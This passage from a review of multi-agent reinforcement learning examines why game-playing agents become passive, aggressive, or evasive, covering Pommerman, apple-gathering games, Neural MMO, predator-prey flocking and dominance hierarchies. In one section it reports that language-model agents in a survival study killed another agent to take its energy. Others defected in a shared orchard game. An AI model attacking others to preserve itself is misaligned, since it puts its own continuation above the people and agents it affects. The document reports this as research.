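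This agent kept using bombs. With both rules on in testing, it won 77.8% of its games against a team of SimpleAgents and lost 8.8%. Without them, it won 34.7% and lost 37.9%. But the network that had only copied SimpleAgent did almost as well with the same two rules, winning 75.6%. The curriculum evidently helped the agent keep its bombing skills during reinforcement learning, but most of the improvement came from the rules.

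Kartal and colleagues instead had some training processes follow a planning program that simulated possible moves a short way ahead. The network learned to copy the planner while also learning from rewards. The planner attacked poorly but rarely died. In 200 games against a motionless opponent, it won 88, drew 108 and killed itself in 4. Networks that learned from it still improved faster than networks that learned from rewards alone, which fits the idea that beginners mainly need to learn how to survive their own attacks. The experiment used a smaller board with only two agents, and ordinary training also made some progress there, so training does not inevitably teach passivity.

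The most recent of these Pommerman studies is from 2024. Huynh, Cao and Wu (2024), in *Multi-Agent Training for Pommerman*, gave agents a small reward e for placing bombs and picking up items, and a game reward R of 1 for each dead enemy and −1 for their own death or a draw. They combined the two as

reward = αe + (1 − α)R, where α = 1 − tanh(1.2x)

Here x is the average number of enemies, from 0 to 2, that die in a game. An untrained agent has x = 0 and α = 1, so it gets some reward for every bomb and no penalty for blowing itself up. When an average of one enemy dies per game, α is about 0.17 and the game reward dominates. If the agent then struggles against a harder opponent, α rises again. When Huynh and colleagues instead reduced α on a fixed schedule, the agent got stuck on the second of three training opponents, although they note that a better schedule might have worked.

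After the curriculum, five copies of the agent trained for 200 million steps against one another and the three training opponents, with no reward for placing bombs. The resulting agent was clearly no longer passive, winning 96% of its games against *Skynet* and 99% against SimpleAgent. But it won only 30% against the weakest of six opponents that used search or communicated with their teammates, and less than 9% against each of the others.

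### When every game is a draw

Self-play can make passivity harder to escape. If both sides stop attacking and the reward depends only on who wins, every game ends in a draw and the agents cannot learn which of their moves were better.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *GAMESMITH*, analysed this problem in October 2026. If every available action leads to the same return R, the average update is

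(R − b) Σₐ π(a) ∇ log π(a) = (R − b) ∇ Σₐ π(a) = 0

where b is the return the algorithm expected. The result is zero because the probabilities of all the actions always add up to 1. The algorithm may still calculate a nonzero advantage for an individual action, for example because it expected a win and got a draw. But these advantages only add noise, so the policy can drift without improving. Penalizing draws does not fix this by itself, since a penalty that follows every action equally gives no information about which action to choose.

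Li and colleagues trained language models to play text games against themselves. On three fixed games, including tic-tac-toe, the share of games ending in a draw rose from 7–13% at the start of training, depending on the model, to 25–31% by the end. On a larger and more varied set of games, it stayed between about 3% and 15%. These were not combat games, and good play in a game like tic-tac-toe naturally leads to a draw. Self-play can therefore make draws more common, but this result is not evidence that the models learned to avoid attacking.

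In a combat game, an attack could still break the deadlock, but passive agents seldom attack and are out of practice when they do. *Skynet* had a milder version of this problem. It received 0 for a draw, and Gao and colleagues partly attribute its slow progress against opponents without bombs to the large number of draws.

Fanti's agents, by contrast, earned a reward for every step they stayed alive. Their rewards could keep rising while they learned almost nothing about fighting, so rising rewards do not show that agents have explored all their options.

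### When retreating earns a reward

Agents can also become passive because an extra reward encourages them to avoid fighting. In September 2026, *LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive NPC Behavior in Multi-Agent Combat Games* gave more details about the squad that backed away from an evasive bot. In each training game, the squad received one of four instructions at random, each with its own rewards. One instruction was to retreat. When the bot also retreated, the squad collected rewards without fighting, and training collapsed after about 1.6 million steps.

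All four instructions used the same network, so experience from these empty games could also damage what the squad had learned about attacking. The designers halved several of the extra rewards and stopped giving the retreat instruction against opponents that might also retreat. The next run finished all 3 million steps without another collapse, and the squad went on to win 93% of its games against the evasive bot. It is unclear which change mattered more.

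Only the squad was learning, while the bot followed a script, so the two sides had not learned a truce together. The problem also differed from the one in Pommerman. The squad had plenty of reward to learn from, but some of it had nothing to do with winning.

### Generals.io, where agents attacked too much

Training agents only on wins and losses can make them too aggressive rather than passive. In Generals.io, an online strategy game, players expand across a grid, build up armies and try to capture the opponent's base. In *Artificial Generals Intelligence*, Straka and Schmid (2025) trained a network to copy human players, then improved it through self-play. When they rewarded only the final result, the agent spent most of its time gathering an army and attacking, and experienced players could fend it off.

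Straka and Schmid then added rewards for having more land, soldiers and castles than the opponent, in a form that doesn't change which strategy is best. Training with these rewards made the agent take fewer unnecessary risks, and it beat the earlier, overly aggressive agent in 71.9% of games.

A year later, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) dropped both the human examples and the extra rewards in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*. Their agent started from random play, and its only rewards were 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. It ranked first in all ten weekly standings during a two-month test on the public one-on-one ladder, and beat the two strongest human players 189 games to 67 and 32 to 18.

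Early in training on a full-size map, agents so rarely captured the opponent's general that they had almost nothing to learn from. Straka and colleagues therefore started the two generals only 2 to 6 cells apart and gradually increased the distance to between 17 and 28 cells. The Pommerman curricula address the same lack of early successes.

Agents are probably less likely to learn passivity in Generals.io than in Pommerman, because a player whose attack fails loses soldiers but is not directly killed. Players also use the same moves to take empty land and to invade enemy territory, so a cautious agent still practises much of what it needs for an attack. Pommerman agents also use bombs for more than fighting, but a single mistake with a bomb can end the game for the agent that placed it.

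Fanti's game falls between these two cases. Swinging the weapon was harmless, and the danger came from the opponent hitting back. Some pacifist agents kept attacking empty space, so they had not given up the attack action altogether, whereas the cautious Pommerman agent had stopped using bombs. Fanti's agents could still have learned early that attacking a nearby opponent went badly and then stopped trying it. But the rewards alone can explain the peace in the medium-competitiveness free-for-alls, because a kill there stopped the killer from collecting more reward. The learning trap is a more useful explanation for the high-competitiveness game, where late attacks should have increased an agent's reward.

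### Training a fresh attacker

Researchers can test whether passivity comes from a training failure by freezing the passive policy and training a new agent against it under the original rewards. If the new agent learns to attack and earns more than a passive agent would in its place, then mutual passivity is not a Nash equilibrium, and the earlier training missed a better option. Large self-play projects already do something similar. Straka and colleagues mention AlphaStar, a system that learned the strategy game StarCraft II, in which agents called "exploiters" trained to find weaknesses in the other agents.

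A comparison of attacking and passive agents should use discounted return, because an attacker might win more fights and still get a lower return, as it would under Fanti's medium rules. In that case, the passive agents learned the behavior that their rewards favored, even if the designer wanted them to fight.

An attacker trained from random play may also learn not to fight. Unless it already knows how to fight, its failure to earn more reward is weak evidence that fighting wouldn't help. Researchers could first train it with a large kill reward or against easy opponents, confirm that it can kill the frozen agent, and then switch to the original rewards. They should also try several attackers, since one might lose its skills during the final stage, as the cautious Pommerman agent did.

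Meisheri and colleagues ran something close to this test when they played other agents against their cautious one. The table shows the results for the network trained only to copy SimpleAgent, over about 1,000 games under each combination of rules.

| Help given to the attacker | Wins | Losses | Draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.1% | 14.9% | 84.0% |
| Breaks out of repetitive loops | 4.8% | 70.9% | 24.2% |
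| Avoids suicidal moves | 2.4% | 1.9% | 95.7% |
| Both | 26.8% | 22.6% | 50.6% |

The cautious agent did not place bombs, so most of the attacker's losses were probably self-inflicted. If a win is worth 1, a loss −1 and a draw 0, an attacker without help would have done better to do nothing. With the help of both rules, it averaged slightly above 0. Attacking this passive opponent was therefore worthwhile only for the more careful attacker. None of these attackers trained against the cautious agent, so one that did could probably gain more.

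In Fanti's high-competitiveness game, a fresh attacker should gain by attacking shortly before the end, though its success would also depend on whether the frozen agent fought back. An agent that had never faced an attack might be an easy victim, even in a game where peace could last if both sides knew how to retaliate. The test can show whether attacking benefits the attacker, but we need other behavioural tests to find out why the passive agents held back.

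## How scarcity and crowding bring fighting back

An agent gains nothing by killing a harmless opponent unless the two are competing for something, such as food, where whatever one agent eats leaves less for the others. In several experiments, researchers varied the food supply or the number of agents sharing it, and the agents mostly fought more when there was less food per agent. It is hard to tell whether they fought because food was short, because they met more often, or because the rewards favoured fighting.

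### Apples and a tagging beam

The cleanest evidence comes from Gathering, a game in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) in which two agents collect apples on a small grid. Each apple is worth 1 point and grows back after a fixed time. Agents can also fire a beam in a straight line, and an agent hit twice is removed from the game for a while. Hits don't change either agent's score, so the only reason to fire is to have the apples to oneself.

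The two players had separate networks, and each learned only from its own rewards. They trained for 40 million steps with deep Q-learning, in episodes of 1,000 steps. Leibo and colleagues varied how long apples took to grow back and how long a tagged player stayed out. They measured aggression as the number of beam shots divided by the time both players were in the game.

Agents became highly aggressive when apples grew back slowly or tagged players stayed out for a long time, but were less aggressive when apples were plentiful or removals were short. These differences appeared early in training and mostly lasted. When an agent's firing rate did change, it almost always rose.

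A simple calculation, which Leibo and colleagues did not make, shows why both settings matter. Suppose an agent collects s apples per step while sharing the map and a apples per step when alone. It takes c steps to aim and fire, during which it collects nothing, and its rival then stays out for T steps. Ignoring discounting and the risk of getting hit first, tagging is worthwhile when

T(a − s) > cs

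If apples are so scarce that an agent would collect twice as many alone as with a rival present, tagging is worthwhile as long as the rival stays out for longer than it takes to hit it. If the agent would collect only a quarter more alone, the rival has to stay out for more than four times as long as it takes to hit it. If apples grow back faster than one agent can eat them, the agent collects just as many with a rival present, so tagging is never worthwhile.

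Leibo and colleagues also found that agents with a higher discount factor were more aggressive, except when apples were so plentiful that even these agents did not learn to attack. The same model explains the general pattern. Suppose a lone agent collects twice as many apples, aiming takes 10 steps and the rival stays out for 25. With a discount factor of 0.99, an attacker gives up the equivalent of 9.6 steps of shared collecting and gains the equivalent of 20.1. At 0.9, it gives up 6.5 and gains only 3.2.

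In Fanti's high-competitiveness game, a higher discount factor should favour peace, because the reward for a kill is immediate and the rewards for survival come later. The opposite should hold in Gathering, where an attacker gives up reward at first and benefits later.

Leibo and colleagues then matched policies from the peaceful settings against policies from the aggressive ones. In most of the settings where individual and collective interests conflicted, the scores formed a prisoner's dilemma. An agent did better by tagging a peaceful rival than by sharing with it, so mutual peace was not an equilibrium, unlike in Kehagias's duel. A peaceful agent did worst when its rival was aggressive. Two aggressive agents typically took turns removing each other, which gave each some time alone with the apples.

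Aggression depended on skill as well as incentives. Agents with larger networks were more aggressive, which Leibo and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of aiming at a rival. Collecting apples is easier to learn because an agent can mostly ignore the other player. Agents that learned from a larger store of past experience were less aggressive, apparently because the extra experience helped them more with dodging than with aiming.

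Firing rate is an imperfect measure of fighting because it includes shots that hit nobody. Agents also give up less by firing when apples are scarce, since they have little else to do while they wait for apples to grow back. This idleness may account for some of the increase in firing, but it would not explain why longer removals also led to more firing.

### From 230 agents to 630

Khan, Zhang and colleagues trained much larger populations in a game called Survival (*Scalable Centralized Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Policy Gradients*, 2018). Each game lasted 200 steps and had 160 food items at the centre of the map. The table shows results from 100 games after training.

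| | 230 agents | 630 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Food items per agent | 0.70 | 0.25 |
| Survivors | 227 | 490 |
| Share of agents that died | 1.3% | 22.2% |
| Food left at the end | 0 | 0 |

Khan and colleagues write that agents in the smaller population (225 in the text, 230 in the results table) gathered food and did not kill each other. In the larger population, agents near the food rushed in to eat while those further away started killing.

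Even the smaller population had only seven items of food for every ten agents, so a shortage alone was not enough to start a fight in this game. Adding agents makes food scarcer and also brings agents into contact more often. The larger population had about 7.5 times as many possible pairs of agents but about 47 times as many deaths. If both populations used the same map, more frequent meetings probably do not explain the whole increase in deaths.

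The rewards make the result harder to interpret. In the main text, Khan and colleagues write that agents receive a reward for killing, and then that killing brings a small negative reward. Their appendix gives a different account:

| Event | Reward |
|---|---|
| Eating a food item | +5 |
| Attacking another agent as part of a group | +1 |
| Attacking another agent alone | −0.1 |
| Dying | −1 |
| Each step | −0.01 |

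According to this list, agents earn points for group attacks whether or not the victim dies. Groups form more easily in a crowd, so the larger population may have fought more partly because these points were easier to earn. Khan and colleagues report that agents near the walls, far from the food, formed teams to take down others.

The biggest problem is that the training objectives differ. In both studies the agents shared a network, but in Fanti's free-for-alls the algorithm scored each agent by its own rewards. Khan and colleagues set out to maximize the sum of all agents' rewards, so a victim's loss counts against the attack.

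If agent A kills agent B and eats food that B would otherwise have eaten, A gains 5 points for the food and loses 0.1 for the attack, so a selfish agent would come out 4.9 points ahead. But B misses out on the same 5 points and loses 1 for dying, which leaves the population 1.1 points worse off. The smaller population's restraint therefore doesn't show that selfish agents would have held back.

The same objective could also encourage fighting far from the food. If two agents attack a third that has no chance of eating, they earn 1 point each and the victim loses 1, so the total rises. This explanation is consistent with where the fighting took place, though Khan and colleagues did not test it by removing the group bonus.

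It is unclear how strongly a victim's loss discouraged its attacker in practice, because the update formula weights each agent's recorded behaviour by that agent's own return, and the record also includes other agents' actions. The scores are also puzzling, because Khan and colleagues report an average reward of 946 for the smaller population, but all the food together was worth only 800. Even if 946 is the total for the whole population, agents must have earned points from something besides food.

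Khan and colleagues adapted their game from *MAgent*, a platform for simulating very large populations (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2017). Agents in *MAgent*'s own food game were less peaceful. They learned to rush for the food at first, but tried to kill each other when two came close. This was a short demonstration without kill counts, so it is unclear why these agents were more violent.

The maintained version of that game, the Farama Foundation's *Gather*, has nearly the same rewards as those in the appendix by Khan and colleagues, but no group bonus. According to its documentation, users should expect no attacks between agents until food is scarce, but the documentation includes no measurements. The Farama Foundation says the attack penalty of 0.1 is meant to discourage attacks on empty cells, so it is not really a penalty for violence. *Gather* would be a good game for separating the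 effects of scarcity and crowding. Researchers could vary the food while keeping the number of agents fixed, then vary the number of agents while keeping the food per agent fixed, and score each agent only by its own rewards.

### When agents create the shortage themselves

In the games above, the designer set the amount of food. In the 2017 paper *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, Perolat, Leibo and colleagues studied a game in which agents could destroy their own food supply. Apples grow back faster when more apples are nearby, and if agents strip an area, nothing grows there until the next episode. Agents can tag each other with a beam that removes the target for 25 steps, and again neither agent gains or loses points directly. Each agent learned independently from its own rewards.

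The agents went through three phases during training:

- **Up to about episode 900:** Apples were plentiful. The agents found no benefit in tagging and quickly learned not to do it.
- **From about episode 900 to 1,500:** The agents had become so good at collecting apples that they wiped out the supply partway through each episode. At the low point, they collected less than half as many apples as they had when they were acting at random.
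- **After about episode 1,500:** Agents discovered that when apples were very scarce, tagging a rival left more for themselves. They then began tagging in less and less severe shortages, and eventually when apples were plentiful.

Fighting helped restore the food supply. Tagged agents could not eat, so fewer agents harvested at once and the apples could grow back. The total harvest recovered to slightly above its original level. When Perolat and colleagues disabled the tagging beam in a similar experiment, the agents used the apples much less sustainably.

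This is strong evidence that learned peace can be temporary. If training had stopped at episode 900, the agents would have seemed peaceful. The rules and rewards never changed after that, but the agents got better at harvesting, which changed the value of attacking. Fanti's agents were also still improving when training ended, although they could not destroy their supply of healing items in this way.

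The experiment also shows that agents can start attacking again after learning not to. The learning algorithm probably helped, because its random actions made agents occasionally try the beam. A policy-gradient agent that has almost stopped attacking may try it too rarely to relearn the behaviour.

Once tagging had spread, no agent could earn more by giving it up alone. Late in training, Perolat and colleagues compared policies that tagged with policies that did not, and taggers earned more no matter how many others tagged. The only equilibrium was for everyone to tag, even though the group would have collected the most if seven agents had not tagged.

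In another version, only one of twelve agents could tag. It drove the others out of part of the map, kept the apple supply there healthy and collected more than any of its rivals typically did. So an agent can use attacks to defend a lasting food supply as well as to win a single apple.

### Language models in the same games

In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, Gallego (2026) asked two language models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, to write the agents' policies as computer code. Ten agents then played Gathering using identical copies of the program. The model received the results and revised its code three times, always instructed to maximize the average reward per agent.

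The models wrote both peaceful and aggressive programs. In one example, the model was given only the average reward. Its program assigned each agent a strip of the map but also made agents fire at close rivals and chase wounded ones. In another, the model was also given measures of equality, sustainability and peace. That program assigned each agent the area it could reach before the others and never fired the beam.

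The average results were almost the same with either kind of feedback. With Gemini, the agents collected 4.59 apples per step when the feedback included the extra measures and 4.58 when it didn't. The map had about 120 places where apples grew, each producing at most one apple every 25 steps, so the maximum was about 4.8 per step. The agents were already collecting nearly all the apples the map could produce, so fighting could do little except change who got them.

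Gallego's setup favours peace for much the same reason as the objective used by Khan and colleagues. A program that helps one copy by hurting another does not raise the average. Apples grew back at a fixed rate in every game, so the experiment does not test the effect of scarcity.

Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026) had language models directly control agents in *OpenSocialJax*, using a version of the apple game that Perolat and colleagues studied. Five agents shared an orchard for five trials of up to 400 steps, and each could carry notes from one trial to the next. An agent could zap a rival, which sent the rival back to a starting point and froze it for 12 steps but didn't change either agent's score.

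All eight models stripped the orchard bare in every trial when playing with copies of themselves. Teams of Claude Opus 5.5 made theirs last much longer than the other teams did by waiting for apples to grow back, but they waited less after the second trial. When a single Claude agent played with four other models, it stopped leaving apples to regrow and wrote in one of its notes, "Apples held back mostly go to others."

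In the earlier experiment, attacks on rivals eventually protected the apples, but here they did not. Another Claude agent noted that zapping the worst offender once or twice had not stopped it. The language models had only five trials to work out a strategy, while the agents trained by Perolat and colleagues took about 1,500 episodes to start fighting over scarce apples. Guo and colleagues focus on apples eaten and how long the orchard lasted, so their main results do not show whether agents zapped more as food ran out.

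Language models have also shown aggression in survival simulations, although, like the agents in *OpenSocialJax*, they were not trained in the game. *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (Masumori and Ikegami, 2025) put two agents side by side with little energy and no food, where either could kill the other and take its energy. GPT-4o attacked in 83% of trials and two Gemini models in 50%, while the other five models never attacked. Telling GPT-4o that it was a player in a simulation game reduced its rate to 17%. All the percentages are multiples of one sixth, so there may have been only six trials per condition. Agents often shared energy in a separate simulation with plenty of food, but it had many more agents, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of scarcity. The models' choices came from their earlier training and the wording of the prompt, so they reveal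 little about what reinforcement learning in a survival game would produce.

### What a shrinking safe zone should do

A shrinking safe zone increases crowding but does not necessarily make attacks more worthwhile. If agents are spread evenly over a circle, halving its radius makes the average agent about four times as likely to have a given opponent within reach. But two agents can share the zone without using it up, so an agent gains no extra safety by killing its neighbour until the circle is too small for both. Before that, they compete mainly for healing items.

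If scarcity drives fighting, agents should become more willing to attack when healing items run short or there is no longer room for everyone. If crowding is the only cause, kills should rise because agents meet more often, but agents should be no more likely to attack any given opponent within reach. Attacks could also become more worthwhile as the game nears its end, as calculated earlier, even if the zone stayed the same size.

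A test would need to count attacks only when an opponent is within reach and compare the counts across zones of different sizes. Researchers could keep each zone's size fixed, end every episode after the same number of steps, and vary the healing items separately. The game would also need to continue after a kill, unlike Fanti's medium-competitiveness duels.

The food experiments described here did not use a shrinking zone. Fanti's game did, but Fanti counted kills per episode, not by zone size, so the results do not show whether agents became more aggressive as the zone closed. Agents may also respond to a smaller zone by leaving it instead of fighting, as some did in Fanti's team games.

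## Fleeing, spreading out and giving way

In Fanti's team games, some agents left the safe zone to get away from opponents. This is very different from staying within reach and not attacking. Unlike restraint, active avoidance is possible only when there is a rival worth avoiding, the agent perceives it in time, and there is somewhere to go.

### Spreading out in Neural MMO

The first version of Neural MMO (Suarez, Du and colleagues, 2019) rewarded agents only for survival, with +1 for each step alive. Agents started at the edge of a tiled map with 32 units of food and 32 of water. They used one unit of each per step and lost health when either ran out. Stepping onto a forest tile gave an agent 5 units of food but stripped the tile, which then had a 2.5% chance of growing back at each step. A lone agent could survive easily, but agents in a crowd soon had to go farther to find food.

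Suarez and colleagues varied the number of agents alive at once and used heat maps, rather than a single score, to show how much of the map the agents visited. On a fixed map, larger populations visited more of it, which the researchers attribute to agents spreading out to avoid competition. The trend was much less clear when the maps varied, because even small populations then explored well.

More agents would cover more ground even if each one wandered at random, so coverage alone is weak evidence of avoidance. *The Neural MMO Platform for Massively Multiagent Research* (Suarez, Du and colleagues, 2021) reports a later experiment in which agents trained for a day in populations of up to 4, 32 or 256. Those from small populations foraged only near their starting points, while those from larger populations learned to range over the whole map. When the researchers put agents from small populations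 into more crowded worlds, the agents stayed too close together and starved. This shows that agents had to learn to spread out and did not do so automatically when crowded.

The 2019 study also varied the number of separately trained populations, each with its own network shared by all its agents. A single population tended to follow one long route into the map, while eight populations took many shorter routes and settled in different regions. *Neural MMO v1.3* (Suarez, Du and colleagues, 2020) repeats these results and adds a map with 32 populations, where the populations seem to have run out of new routes.

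Suarez and colleagues suggest that agents can't outcompete copies of themselves, so each population looks for an area with enough food for all its members. This is plausible, but separate networks might also settle on different routes by chance and then keep improving the first one they found. Training each population alone and comparing the routes would help distinguish these explanations.

It is also unclear how much of this spreading out was related to combat. The 2021 experiment had combat switched off, so its agents were evidently looking for food that others had not taken rather than avoiding attacks.

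The 2019 study offers more direct evidence that agents paid attention to each other. The researchers placed an imaginary second agent on each tile near a trained agent and mapped how the value function's prediction changed. After only a few minutes of training, the maps showed a bull's-eye pattern of avoidance around the agent. Agents in the combat version had good reason to keep their distance, because a close-range attack killed a fresh opponent in one blow, so whoever struck first won.

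Although these agents kept their distance, they also learned to attack opportunistically from the edge of their range. In the 2021 tests on small maps, trained agents that could fight killed an average of one other agent each and lived for 52 steps, compared with 132 steps for agents that only foraged. The fighters ended up about half as far from their starting points as the foragers, perhaps because they died sooner.

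Later versions of Neural MMO are hard to compare with the early maps. Version 1.3 replaced the reward for each step alive with a single −1 at death. For a given discount factor, this does not change which behavior is best. An agent that lives for T steps has a return of (1 − γ^T)/(1 − γ) under the old reward and −γ^T under the new one, and anything that raises the average of one raises the average of the other. However, the discount factor also fell from 0.99 to 0.95, which cut the present value of a reward 100 steps away from 0.37 to about 0.006. Agents therefore had much less reason to prepare for a distant food shortage.

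Version 1.3 also added skills that improve with use. The 2021 version added computer-controlled characters and equipment, and measured exploration by distance from the starting point instead of map coverage. Version 2.0 let researchers replace the single survival goal with tasks they set. Suárez and colleagues write that the survival goal was too broad and kept favoring a few dominant strategies, and agents within a team had specialized only to a limited extent.

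### Fleeing from predators

Li, Li and Zhao (2023), in *Predator-prey survival pressure is sufficient to evolve swarming behaviors*, studied flight in a simpler game. They trained three predators and ten prey together in a square arena where an agent leaving on one side came back on the opposite side. A predator received +1 for touching a prey agent, which received −1 but stayed in the game. Both kinds of agent also received a small penalty for accelerating and turning. None of the rewards depended on whether prey stayed together.

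The prey nevertheless learned to flock. Over 2,000 episodes, the average distance from a prey agent to its nearest neighbor fell from 22% to about 19% of the greatest distance possible in the arena. Alignment between neighbors, measured from 0 for opposite directions to 1 for the same direction, rose from 0.65, about what random headings would produce, to 0.82. Once a flock had formed, alignment reached about 0.96.

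Flocking seems to have offered some protection. Predators sometimes slowed down and gave up the chase when their target joined a flock, although they also learned to break flocks up and catch the stragglers. In *Emergent Escape-based Flocking Behavior using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Hahn, Phan and colleagues (2019) had earlier designed the predator to be easily distracted when several prey were nearby, but Li and colleagues got flocking without this assumption.

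The researchers also varied the conditions that flight depends on. When they trained prey without predators, neither distance nor alignment changed. When agents could see only a third of the way across the arena, flocking was much weaker and alignment reached only 0.75. In an arena with walls and a penalty of 0.1 for touching them, prey swam in circles, a behavior known as swirling. The predators in this version followed a fixed rule of always heading for the nearest prey.

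A follow-up, *Unveiling Complex Collective Behaviors from Simple Rewards* (Mi, Li and colleagues, 2026), examined how prey decide where to go. The position of the nearest predator had the largest effect on how they turned. Prey gathered along the lines where two predators were equally far away (the boundaries of a Voronoi diagram), and moved to the new boundary when the predators moved. Prey that flee toward the same line end up close together, so flocking may be largely a side effect of individual flight. Consistent with this, prey still aligned and flocked after retraining without information about their neighbors' headings.

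Prey can also defend themselves either by staying in a group or by fleeing alone. *Evolution of Fear and Social Rewards in Prey-Predator Relationship* (2025) describes a simulation in which the prey's reward settings evolved. In one run, one lineage formed larger groups, while another turned away more strongly from nearby predators.

The prey in Li and colleagues' study had no weapon, so fleeing was their only defense. *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (2025) describes foraging agents that could normally hurt predators. Agents without this ability moved in much the same way and survived for about as long, which suggests that the agents had mainly learned to evade predators rather than fight them.

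### Giving way on a collision course

Two agents can also avoid each other when neither is a predator. In *Deep Learning Agents Trained for Avoidance Behave Like Hawks and Doves*, Reddi and Vinnicombe (2025) used deep Q-learning to train two agents to cross a 64 × 64 grid, each from one edge to the opposite one. Each agent received a reward for arriving, a small penalty for each step and a large penalty for a collision, which ended the episode. Each agent could see the other's position and recent movements.

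The researchers tried two symmetric layouts, and in both the agents learned unequal roles. When they started face to face, one went straight ahead and the other stepped aside. When their paths crossed at right angles, one went straight and the other waited.

The rewards explain why. Let r_s be the return from going straight without a collision, r_a the return from avoiding the other agent, and r_d the return from a collision. Their order is

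r_s > r_a > r_d

When one agent goes straight and the other avoids it, neither can do better by changing its behavior alone. There are two such equilibria, since either agent can be the one that goes straight. If both avoid, either could do better by going straight, and if both go straight, either could do better by avoiding. The hawk-dove game has the same structure when the harm from injury outweighs the value of the prize.

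There is also a symmetric equilibrium in which each agent goes straight with probability

q = (r_s − r_a)/(r_s − r_d)

A simple calculation, which Reddi and Vinnicombe do not make, helps explain why the agents did not end up with equal roles. Suppose the returns are 10 for going straight without a collision, 8 for avoiding and −10 for a collision. With equal roles, each agent would go straight 10% of the time. If one agent starts going straight 15% of the time, the other gets an average of only 7 from going straight, compared with 8 from avoiding, so it learns to avoid more often. Going straight then becomes better for the first agent, and the difference grows until the roles are fixed.

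Chance decides which agent gets the better role. Reddi and Vinnicombe report that the agent that first finds its target learns to take the direct route, and the other agent then has to go around. They do not say how many times they repeated the training. The outcome is unequal but not wasteful, because one detour is enough to prevent a collision.

The agent that gives way has learned alongside an opponent that does not swerve, so avoiding that opponent is its best response. It isn't necessarily more cautious by nature, and it isn't trying to help its opponent.

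### Who yields to whom

In larger groups, the same process can produce a pecking order. In *Emergent Dominance Hierarchies in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Rachum, Nakar and colleagues (2024) trained groups of six agents in a game called Chicken Coop. The game randomly pairs the agents, and each chooses to play hawk or dove. When a hawk meets a dove, the hawk gets 5 and the dove gets −2. Two doves get 0 each, and two hawks get −10 each. Each agent has its own network and sees only its opponent's ID number.

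Rachum and colleagues defined an agent's aggressiveness as the share of rounds in which it played hawk. For each pair, they compared the two agents' aggressiveness against each other and counted the more aggressive one as dominant if the difference was more than 0.55. For example, if agent A plays hawk in 95% of its rounds against B, and B plays hawk in 5% of them, the difference is 0.90 and A is dominant.

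In the populations examined closely, every pair developed a dominance relationship. An agent could yield to one opponent and dominate another. The arrangement was stable because a subordinate that played hawk would usually meet another hawk and get −10 instead of −2.

Across 300 populations, Rachum and colleagues found 248 different hierarchies. Only 17 of these contained a cycle, such as A dominating B, B dominating C and C dominating A. The other 231 were rankings from top to bottom.

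A rough calculation suggests that the order was close to random. Six agents can form 720 simple rankings. If about 283 populations each had a random ranking, we would expect around 234 different rankings, close to the 231 observed. The game reliably produced a hierarchy but apparently did not favor any particular agent.

The more of the ID numbers the researchers replaced with random ones, the smaller the differences between paired agents became, because an agent can't consistently yield to one opponent and dominate another if it can't tell them apart.

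New agents could also learn an existing hierarchy. Rachum and colleagues replaced some members of experienced groups with untrained newcomers. In groups with two experienced agents and four newcomers, a median of 80% of the relationships among the newcomers matched the original hierarchy, compared with about 50% expected by chance.

This is surprising because the experienced agents could directly enforce only the relationships they were part of. Perhaps a low-ranking newcomer lost so often to the experienced agents that it also began yielding to other newcomers. The experiment does not test this explanation.

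These hierarchies were also less stable in preliminary runs with higher learning rates, where agents settled into a rank for a while and then moved to another. Chicken Coop has no space to move around in, so it shows how agents can learn whom to yield to, but not how they would keep out of each other's way.

### If the threat disappears

Agents flee from opponents that would attack and yield to opponents that would not swerve. Agents that hold back from attacking can share a space with opponents that also do not attack, as in Fanti's medium-competitiveness free-for-alls, where a kill would have stopped the killer from receiving further rewards.

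If the threat disappears, the agents' expected behavior depends on which of these causes applies and whether the agents keep learning, because agents with a fixed policy may keep a habit that no longer helps. The table lists the predictions.

| Behavior | What changes | With a fixed policy | After further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restraint under Fanti's medium rules | Opponent never attacks | Still does not attack | Still has no reason to attack |
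| Spreading out | Rivals for food are gone | May keep roaming out of habit | Stays closer to the start if there is enough food |
| Fleeing | Predators are gone | Stops dodging, but may still move with others | Moves less, because movement has a cost |
| Giving way | Opponent always yields | May keep yielding | Goes straight or plays hawk |

Two studies bear on the prediction about fleeing. When Li and colleagues removed the predators after training, the prey still faced the same way as their neighbors. Mi and colleagues also found that the prey kept facing the same way, but they no longer moved closer together. These results are consistent with the prey acting partly from habit and partly in response to predators.

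However, the prey may not have been able to tell that the predators were gone. Both studies filled empty slots in an agent's observations with zeros. A predator's relative position is also zero when it is exactly where the prey is, so a missing predator could look much like one that had just caught the prey. When Mi and colleagues deliberately set the predator's relative position to zero in the walled arena, the prey swirled. A better test would give prey a separate signal for whether a predator is present.

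None of these studies tested the prediction about giving way, but the Chicken Coop rewards make it clear. Against an opponent that always plays dove, an agent gets 0 for playing dove and 5 for playing hawk. A subordinate would therefore gain by playing hawk once its opponents were harmless, though it would first have to try hawk often enough to learn this.

*Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021) includes a test in which one aggressive agent joins a peaceful group of eight agents that hold territory. The test's designers expect groups that remember how to defend themselves to do much better than groups that share territory just as fairly but have forgotten how to fight.

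## How to tell restraint from cooperation, fear and inability

### The bots that were said to have found peace

In 2013, a story spread online about computer-controlled players, or bots, that had stopped fighting in the shooting game Quake III Arena. Crookes (2013), in *Did AI robots from Quake III Arena video game bring about world peace?*, retold it from an anonymous forum thread. A player had supposedly set 16 bots to fight each other on a server in 2007 and returned four years later to find them standing still, facing one another. The player suggested they had learned to survive by making peace. When the player shot at one, they all ran for their weapons and killed the player's character.

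According to HuffPost's *'Quake 3 Arena' Bots Evolve World Peace After Four-Year War*, the thread also claimed that each bot had built up a 512-megabyte file of learned tactics. HuffPost later updated the article to say that the original post was a joke.

Crookes asked Graeme Devine, who designed the game, whether bots could end up just standing around. Devine said they could, but probably because of a number-precision error. Computers usually store fractional numbers with a fixed number of digits, so larger numbers are less precise. For example, after four years, a clock that counts seconds in the standard 32-bit floating-point format can only move in jumps of eight seconds. Devine did not say which number would cause the problem in the bots' case. Devine also suggested that the bots "may be blind".

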